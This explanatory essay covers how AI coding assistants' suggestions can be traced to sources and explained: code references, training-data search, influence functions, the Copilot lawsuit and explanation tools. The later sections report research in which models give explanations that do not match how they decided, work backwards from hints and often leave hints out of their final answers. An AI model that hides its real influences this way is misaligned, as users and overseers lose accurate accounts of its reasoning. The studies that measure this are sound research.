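This line starts a web page built with React, a popular JavaScript library. It appears word for word in thousands of files, under many different licences, because it is the conventional way to do the job. A programmer who had read React's documentation would probably write the same thing. (At about 65 characters, the line would also need matching code around it to reach the current length.)

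The index covers every public repository on GitHub, not just those used to train the model. A suggestion can therefore match code that wasn't in the training data, including code written after training ended. It could also match an earlier Copilot suggestion that another user accepted and published.

A long match with unusual names or an odd comment is much better evidence of copying than a match with a common exercise like FizzBuzz. Even then, the text may have come from the prompt. If the programmer had a copied library file open, the model could reproduce part of it without having memorised it.

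The absence of a match proves just as little. Suppose a public project contains the first of these loops and Copilot suggests the second:

```python
# Public code
total = 0
for item in basket.items:
    total += item.price * item.quantity

# Suggestion
amount = 0
for line in order.lines:
    amount += line.price * line.quantity
```

The two are identical apart from their names, but a search for long stretches of identical text would find nothing. Even a better search would not show where the suggestion came from, because thousands of programmers have written this loop independently.

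*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that tolerates this kind of renaming. It first uses embeddings to find the 100 most similar snippets in a collection, then ranks them with Winnowing, an established method for detecting plagiarism. Winnowing removes comments and spaces, cuts the code into overlapping runs of five characters and converts each run into a number. It then keeps the smallest of every four consecutive numbers. Two pieces of code that share eight characters in a row therefore have at least one kept number in common. Renaming a variable changes only the runs that include part of its name.

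In tests with some names replaced, the combined method did about as well as Winnowing alone on 30-token fragments, and up to 5.4 percent better on fragments of 60 tokens or more. Its main advantage is speed, because Winnowing alone takes too long on the billions of files in a modern training set.

The test fragments were pieces of known files, some with random strings in place of recurring names. Using known files made it possible to check the answers, but the test shows only that the tool can find a fragment's source when one exists. Code from a model may have no single origin, so Gurioli and colleagues left out code with added or changed statements and code that does the same job in a different way. They also state that their tool does not establish whether a similarity results from memorisation.

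### References from Amazon and Google

Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, has a similar feature. AWS's *Using code references* explains that in Visual Studio the suggestion's description includes the type of reference, so the programmer can see it before accepting the code. This is better than finding it in a log afterwards. For accepted suggestions, AWS logs the location, the licence, the referenced source and the fragment of code that the reference covers. The fragment is useful when only two lines of a ten-line suggestion match.

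In a video about CodeWhisperer, an earlier version of the assistant, AWS describes the comparison differently, saying that the tracker flags suggestions that resemble open-source training data. If the tracker does search the training data, a match shows that the model could have learned the code from that source, but not that it did.

In Kiro, a newer Amazon editor, code references are off by default, and the setting that turns them on is labeled "Allow Kiro to generate code with references". A user who has never opened the settings may not know the feature exists.

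Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works* says that Google cites a source when its assistant quotes from it at length. When several pages contain the same text, the company tries to point to a popular one, according to Google's *Generative Code Assistance*. That is sensible for someone who wants to read more, but it may credit the wrong person, because a copy can easily get more visitors than the original.

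None of these notices includes instructions on what the programmer should do next. The user who posted about the licence log also asked whether they had to avoid suggestions whose licences didn't suit their software, and whether they should publish the log with an open-source project. Google says on its help page that users are responsible for complying with licences. GitHub offers some legal protection to Copilot Business and Enterprise customers who block matching suggestions, or who allow them and comply with the licences cited.

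### Searching what the model was trained on

Outsiders can't search Copilot's training data, but some models' training data is public. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of it for text that appears word for word in a model's reply. The largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

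The search is possible because the researchers indexed the training text in advance, sorting every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. To find the longest match for a phrase, the tool looks up where the phrase would go in that order and compares it with the entries just before and after it. It does this from every position in the reply at once.

Most of the matches are of no interest, since phrases like "one of the" appear everywhere. OLMoTrace therefore multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each matching stretch:

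```text
score of a stretch = frequency(t₁) × frequency(t₂) × … × frequency(tₙ)
```

A long stretch of rare tokens gets a very low score. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, one for every 20 tokens in the reply, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply of 458 tokens, which is far too slow for ghost text but acceptable when someone asks where a suggestion came from.

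In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a competition math problem, and the tool found one of its calculations, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the training data. The model may have remembered that step, or it may have been able to do the calculation anyway, and the search can't show which. Liu and colleagues warn users not to conclude that the matching documents caused the output.

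OLMoTrace would need changes to trace code well. Its matches can't continue past the end of a line or past a full stop that is its own token. This makes sense for prose, but in code it would limit every match to a single line and could split `order.items` at the dot.

GitHub could build a similar search for Copilot using its own training data. A reference would then mean that the model had definitely been trained on the matching code, but the search would also make it easier to find private information or copyrighted text in the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own tool.

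### Estimating the influence of training examples

Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining the model. They do this by calculating the effect of giving the example very slightly less weight in training.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

```text
influence of z on s = gradient(s)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × gradient(z)
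```

Here z is the training example and s is the suggestion. Each gradient lists how the model's error on that text would change if each weight changed slightly. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also makes s more likely. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average error over all the training data rises as the weights move away from their final values.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradients are (1, 1) for the suggestion, (2, 0) for training example A and (0, 1) for training example B. Without H, A scores 2 and B scores 1. Suppose the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. Dividing each score by the curvature of the matching weight gives 0.5 for A and 2 for B, so B becomes the more influential example. The rest of the training data strongly constrains the first weight, so removing A would hardly change it.

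H has one entry for every pair of weights. For a completion model with four billion parameters, such as JetBrains' Mellum, that would be 16 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate H or leave it out. Different approximations can produce different rankings of the examples.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions on small language models. They trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text without any sentence that had a particular feature, such as the agreement between "boy" and "himself". If only the first model learned the pattern, the removed sentences must have taught it, and a good method should rank them highly. They ran a similar test with facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland.

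The sentences the methods ranked as influential were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the feature in question. The largest models in the study were trained on 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the OLMo data, and the researchers still scored only a sample of the sentences. The study did not test code.

Ruis and colleagues applied influence functions to larger models in 2025, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and their results bear more directly on code. The most influential documents often contained the answer when a model responded to a factual question. They usually didn't when it solved a mathematical problem, but tended to show how to solve problems of that kind, often with formulas or code. Each document also had less influence on average than it did for factual questions. If completion works in a similar way, `sum(… for item in order.items)` may come from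 training on a very large number of files that add things up, and no single file would satisfy a user who asks where the suggestion came from.

Removing one example at a time also has the problem that arose with the two clues about the median. If thousands of projects contain `order.items`, the model would be just as likely to suggest it without any one of them. Each project would get a score near zero, even though together they cause the suggestion.

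The estimates can also be wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that in large language models they sometimes correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove training examples or change their weight. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. A company that wanted to avoid paying authors, for instance, could pick one that assigns little influence to their code. For now, influence functions are more useful for studying what models learn from than for deciding who deserves credit for a line of code.

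### The Copilot lawsuit and the EU's disclosure rule

Programmers who had published code on GitHub sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot could reproduce their code without the attribution their licences require. Their complaint included examples in which Copilot's output matched their own code "essentially verbatim". They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that forbids removing copyright information, such as the author's name or the licence terms, from a work.

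On September 16, 2026, the appeals court upheld the dismissal of this claim. It accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue. But Miller reasoned that Copilot creates a new work that never contained the information, rather than removing the information from an existing copy. The court declined to consider a separate argument about the model's input because the programmers had forfeited it.

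Two groups that had filed briefs in the case welcomed the result. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the lawsuit an attempt to stretch a narrow rule into a new source of liability. *Doe v. Github* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, adds that the ruling doesn't protect all AI-generated code. Close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the copyright information, and copying can still break copyright law in other ways.

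The case is not over, because the appeal covered only the DMCA claim and the complaint also contains two claims for breach of contract. The complaint doesn't claim ordinary copyright infringement, so the ruling doesn't settle whether companies may train models on public code. Under the ruling, a missing copyright notice on similar code is not enough to make a vendor liable under this section of the DMCA, so vendors face less legal pressure to provide code references.

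The European Union regulates training data more directly. Article 53 of its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, companies must list the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, the domains that supplied the most content.

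A summary like this could list GitHub as a source of training code without naming any repositories. A programmer could use it to learn what kinds of data a model was trained on, but not to trace a suggested line to its source. A small model that only completes code may also fall outside the rule, which applies to models that can perform a wide range of tasks.

### Recording which lines the assistant wrote

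Some tools record which code came from an assistant. *FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) presents a VS Code extension that monitors Copilot's log and saves a snapshot of the files whenever the programmer accepts an inline suggestion or an agent edits the code. The extension can then colour each character according to the edit that introduced it. Some earlier tools estimated which code came from an assistant using signs such as the size of an insertion.

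The researchers tried it with 18 computer science students and got usable data from 16. The students who worked in pairs left nearly all the writing and editing to the agent, while those who worked alone varied more. The record does not include rejected inline suggestions.

The record of an agent's edit includes an identifier that researchers can use to find the written request behind it. An inline suggestion has no such request. FlightRecorder could show that Copilot added the end of the billing line at 10:42 on a Tuesday, but not that `pricing.py` was in the prompt or that the receipt mentioned tax.

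Such records could still make code references more useful. If a company knew which lines came from an assistant, it could run a slower, more thorough search on those lines, including any that programmers had altered, before releasing its software.

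## Explanations written in words

An editor could also explain a suggestion in a sentence. For the billing line, the explanation might read "adds up the price of each item, including tax" or "suggested because the receipt prints a total including tax". A programmer can check the first by reading or running the line, but the second is a claim about why the model suggested it, which they can't confirm by reading the code.

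### Describing what the code does

In *IVIE*, Yan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a version of VS Code that labels each Copilot suggestion as it appears. For a one-line suggestion, short phrases under the code explain its parts, such as a function call and its arguments. For a longer one, a summary of each block appears in the right margin, and hovering over a line shows the labels for its parts. The labels disappear when the programmer accepts the code or clicks elsewhere, and a button shows explanations for the whole file.

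Ivie copies the ghost text and sends it to a separate model, GPT-3.5, which splits the code into parts and explains each in fewer than 15 words. The billing line might get these labels:

```text
pricing.price_with_tax(item)    Price of one item, tax included.
for item in order.items         Goes through every item in the order.
```

A programmer who reads "price of one item" may notice that the line ignores the quantity. But GPT-3.5 receives only the suggestion, without `pricing.py` or the rest of the file, so it has to infer from the name what `price_with_tax` does. If a colleague had changed that function to subtract a discount as well, the label would be plausible but wrong.

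Yan and colleagues tested Ivie with 32 people, nearly all graduate students in computer science. About two thirds had never used Copilot. Each did two five-minute tasks with OpenCV, an image-processing library that few of them knew well, using Ivie for one task and a chat plugin for the other. GPT-3.5 generated the explanations for both tools. After each task, participants answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the function call Copilot had suggested.

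Participants got 90.2 percent of the questions right after using Ivie and 65.0 percent after using the chat. They also answered faster after using Ivie, in 2.8 seconds instead of 3.6. Four people ended the chat task with code that produced an error, and nobody did with Ivie.

The questions were about the meaning of the function and its arguments, so short labels suited them. When the researchers checked 12 participants' recordings, the chat's descriptions matched the correct answers slightly more often than Ivie's did (88.9 percent versus 83.3 percent), but participants had to find them in much longer replies. Ivie's advantage therefore seems to have come from how short its explanations were and where they appeared.

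The researchers had also piloted the tasks until they were confident that Ivie's explanations would make sense. The study shows how people using an unfamiliar library benefit from good labels, but it did not test wrong ones. Some participants considered labels unnecessary for code they already understood, and 22 of the 32 found it useful to be able to ask the chat follow-up questions.

More recent tools have not removed the need for such help. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a web version of tic-tac-toe with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only general syntax. The paper concludes that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

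A description of the code can also show what purpose the tool has assumed. In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) describe a spreadsheet tool that turns a request into code and then translates the code back into plain steps. In their example, a user asks for average monthly sales, and the steps include dividing the sales column by 12. If each row of the table already covers a single month, the user can see that the tool has misunderstood. They can then edit the steps to change the code.

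The programmer can compare the steps in an inline suggestion with what they had in mind. For example, the words "tax included" would be enough to alert someone who needed a total for a customs form.

### Reconstructing the reasons

*Beyond Autocomplete* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotLens, a design meant to explain why an assistant wrote what it did. CopilotLens works with Kilo Code, an open-source coding agent, so it explains finished tasks rather than inline suggestions. When the agent finishes, a side panel lists each file it changed, with a short summary of the change.

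The programmer can then ask for more detail about a particular change. An AI model compares the change with the whole project and lists existing functions, classes or documents that "likely guided" the agent. It also names the coding conventions the agent followed and can propose other ways to write the code, with their trade-offs.

If an agent had written the billing line, CopilotLens might list `price_with_tax` as an influence and link to `pricing.py`. It might also suggest adding up the prices first and applying the tax once, which could change the total through rounding. Both the influence and the alternative would help someone decide whether to keep the line.

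Ye and colleagues say that the panel reveals the agent's "thought process", but "likely guided" is a more accurate description. The analysis starts from the finished code and looks for related material in the project, so it could produce much the same list for code a person wrote. The link lets the programmer confirm that `pricing.py` contains a matching function, but not that the agent relied on that function or even opened the file.

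Agents open files and run searches as separate steps, which a log can record. A tool could therefore partly check its list of likely influences against the files the agent actually read, but the paper describes no such check.

The paper presents a design and leaves evaluation to future work. No user study of CopilotLens seems to have appeared by December 2026, so it is unknown whether its explanations help programmers judge code or only make them feel better informed.

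### Asking the chat

Without such a tool, a programmer can ask in the chat, "Why did you suggest that?" The question often goes to a different model from the one that made the suggestion, because Copilot uses a specialised model for inline suggestions and a general-purpose one for the chat.

The chat model also works from different context. It has the prompt that produced the suggestion only if the editor saved it and passed it on. By the time the programmer asks, the accepted line is part of the file, so the chat model may infer a connection between the tax and the receipt.

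Asking the same model would not guarantee a true answer either. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a model's decision Y and its explanation Z as the results of two separate functions:

```text
Y = f(X, U_Y)
Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)
```

X is the prompt, and the U terms cover everything else that affects the output, such as the model's learned tendencies and the random choice of tokens. The explanation produced by g depends on the decision, but it need not describe how f produced that decision.

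The same model does have one advantage if it receives the original prompt and suggestion again, followed by the question. It repeats much the same internal computation on that text and can use the results in its answer, whereas another model may process the text quite differently.

### What models report about their own answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku had this advantage too, but when asked how it added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school. That explanation did not match the computation that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

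Anthropic also found a case in which the written steps were accurate. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers detected an intermediate step representing the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, its explanation sometimes included a calculation of which they found no trace. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to steps that led to the hinted result. So even if some of a model's explanations are faithful, the next one may not be.

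Tracing a model's computation takes hours even for a short prompt, so many researchers instead test its explanations by planting a hint in the prompt. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

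The models switched in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, found that they acknowledged the hint in their written thinking in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not consistently higher for larger models. Models acknowledged the illicit answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but a reminder of their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5 percent of the time.

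By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the thinking texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. But their task was to select an answer, not to list their influences, which may be the only reason they left out the hint. A user who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

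The results also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 put Qwen3.5-27B's rate at 68.3 percent, while a method that began with keyword matching put it at 98.9 percent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites shifts of this size as a reason to compare the thinking with the answer directly instead of relying on one overall score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers can't observe a model's decision process, so they use indirect tests that can lead to different conclusions.

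Young also cites a result from Cornish and Rogers that may be more relevant to code completion. They found that on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. The clues in a programmer's file, such as the words on the receipt, are mostly helpful. If this pattern holds for code, a model could use these clues constantly and rarely mention them.

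Hint tests use prompts that are designed to mislead the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses ordinary cases instead. A model makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

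```text
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If the second model is right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent of the time with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 0.3.

All 18 models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, had positive scores, from 0.11 to 0.37. Their explanations were also more helpful than those from other models that had reached the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that a model has some useful information about how it decides, and a reason to send the programmer's "why?" to the same model that wrote the completion.

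For 5 to 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, all five models making predictions were wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men. The stated principle was plausible but did not describe how the model chose.

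These were yes-or-no decisions about people described by a few features. A code model can write a line in thousands of ways, and nobody has shown that its explanations would be equally useful for predicting what it will write.

### Training models to report their influences

Researchers have also tried to train models to give more faithful explanations. Cheah and colleagues inserted words or phrases into questions and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model infers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the story says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might instead infer that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation would then mention the word "secretly".

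The training used reinforcement learning with a simple reward:

```text
reward = 1 if the insertion changed the answer and the explanation mentions it
         1 if the insertion changed nothing and the explanation leaves it out
         0 otherwise
```

A model can't do well by mentioning every insertion or by mentioning none. Before training, the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it was close to zero. After training, it was 0.664, and 0.691 on questions from a source the training had not used. If half the insertions had changed the answer and both kinds of mistake were equally common, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that about 83 percent of the explanations correctly mentioned an insertion that changed the answer or correctly left out one that didn't.

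Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became about as good at this, but still struggled to mention the influential words when explaining their decisions unless they were separately trained to do so.

The training transferred poorly to other kinds of influence. After training on random insertions, Llama3.1-8B improved somewhat at reporting the influence of a user's opinion, but Qwen3-8B did not. Training on opinions did not help either model report the influence of random insertions. Training a code model to report the influence of comments and function names might therefore teach it little about reporting the influence of recent edits.

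Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained copies of a model to answer questions about the original. In one task, the original received a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the copy had to describe how removing the hint would change the answer. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B described the effect exactly right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B trained to explain the same Qwen model. The untrained Qwen was right 8.9 percent of the time and rarely reported that a hint had made a difference, although about half of the hints had.

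In another task, trained models described what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B represented. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B did well, but so did the earlier Llama-3-8B. A version with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse. The advantage seems to come from similar internal activity, so the explainer doesn't have to be the same model.

A vendor could adapt this method to code completion. It would remove snippets or comments from many saved prompts, record how the suggestions changed, and train a copy of the completion model to predict the changes. When asked about the billing line, the copy might output that without the snippet from `pricing.py`, the original model would have written `item.price`.

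This would be a learned version of attribution by removal, with the same weakness. When either of two clues is enough to produce the suggestion, as in the median example, the copy could learn to produce reports that neither matters. Li and colleagues also warn that users should check such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. For a single puzzling suggestion, the editor might as well remove the snippet and run the model again.

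### Explanations and trust in code review

Unlike these studies, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) measured whether explanations make programmers trust a tool more. It studied code review, in which a programmer decides whether a project should accept a proposed change.

Thirty-four people with programming experience, including eight students, each reviewed nine changes to an open-source collection of Python algorithms, with advice from GPT-4o. For three of the changes, participants saw only a recommendation to accept or reject. For another three, they also saw a list of review comments. For the other three, the tool also highlighted relevant parts of the code, and hovering over a highlight showed a detailed explanation.

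| What participants saw | Mean trust (1–5) | Agreed with the AI | Mean time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89.2% | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, comments, highlights and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% | 166 seconds |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only two differences were statistically significant. Trust was higher with the full explanations than with the recommendation alone, and agreement was higher with comments than with the recommendation alone. The drop in agreement from 89.2 to 77.5 percent and the differences in time could be due to chance.

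Every recommendation matched the project's real decision, so the AI was equally reliable in all three conditions. Participants still rated it more reliable when it gave full explanations. The extra trust was deserved, but participants couldn't have known that. Because the AI never gave bad advice, the experiment can't show whether explanations would have helped people notice bad advice or made them more likely to follow it.

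GPT-4o wrote the detailed explanations after making its recommendation. The highlights were supposed to mark the code that most influenced the decision, but nobody measured that influence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may be post-hoc rationalisations. The study therefore shows that explanations can increase trust even when nobody has established that they are faithful.

Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations gave participants more to question. In one case, the AI recommended rejecting a change. A participant found the AI's argument plausible but thought it contradicted the recommendation, so they accepted the change. That was a sensible use of the explanation, but the AI's recommendation matched the project's own decision to reject the change.

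A mistake in the random assignment also caused some sets of changes to appear more often with one level of explanation than another, so some of the differences may have come from the code itself. The results may not apply to code completion, because the detailed explanations averaged 473 words per change, far too long to read beside ghost text.

### When a false reason can help

An explanation can be wrong about why the model wrote a line of code and still help the programmer find an error. For example, the explanation in the chat might be that the model included tax because of the receipt. Even if that reason is wrong, a programmer who needs a total for a customs form learns that the line includes tax and can reject it. The wrong reason matters only if the programmer relies on it to guide the tool's later suggestions.

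An explanation that misdescribes the code can also expose a bug. If the chat describes the line as multiplying each price by the quantity, a careful reader will look for the multiplication and find it missing, but someone in a hurry may take the description as confirmation that the code is right.

An explanation that contains no new evidence raises trust without good reason. The label "tax included" adds nothing to the name `price_with_tax`, and it would read the same if the function were broken. A model that has misunderstood the code's purpose may repeat the misunderstanding in its explanation. Gordon and colleagues recall a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. ChatGPT wrongly said they were, the lawyer submitted them to a court, and the judge imposed a fine. The researchers advise against relying on a language model alone to check its own output.

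ColDeco, a spreadsheet tool, bases part of its explanation on how the program behaves. In one example, a generated formula is supposed to combine the initials of people's first, middle and last names. ColDeco groups the rows by how the formula handles them, so rows with a missing result stand out from those that worked.

An editor could similarly run the billing line on a sample order for three copies of a $10 item. With tax at 20 percent, the customer should pay $36, but the programmer would see a total of $12.
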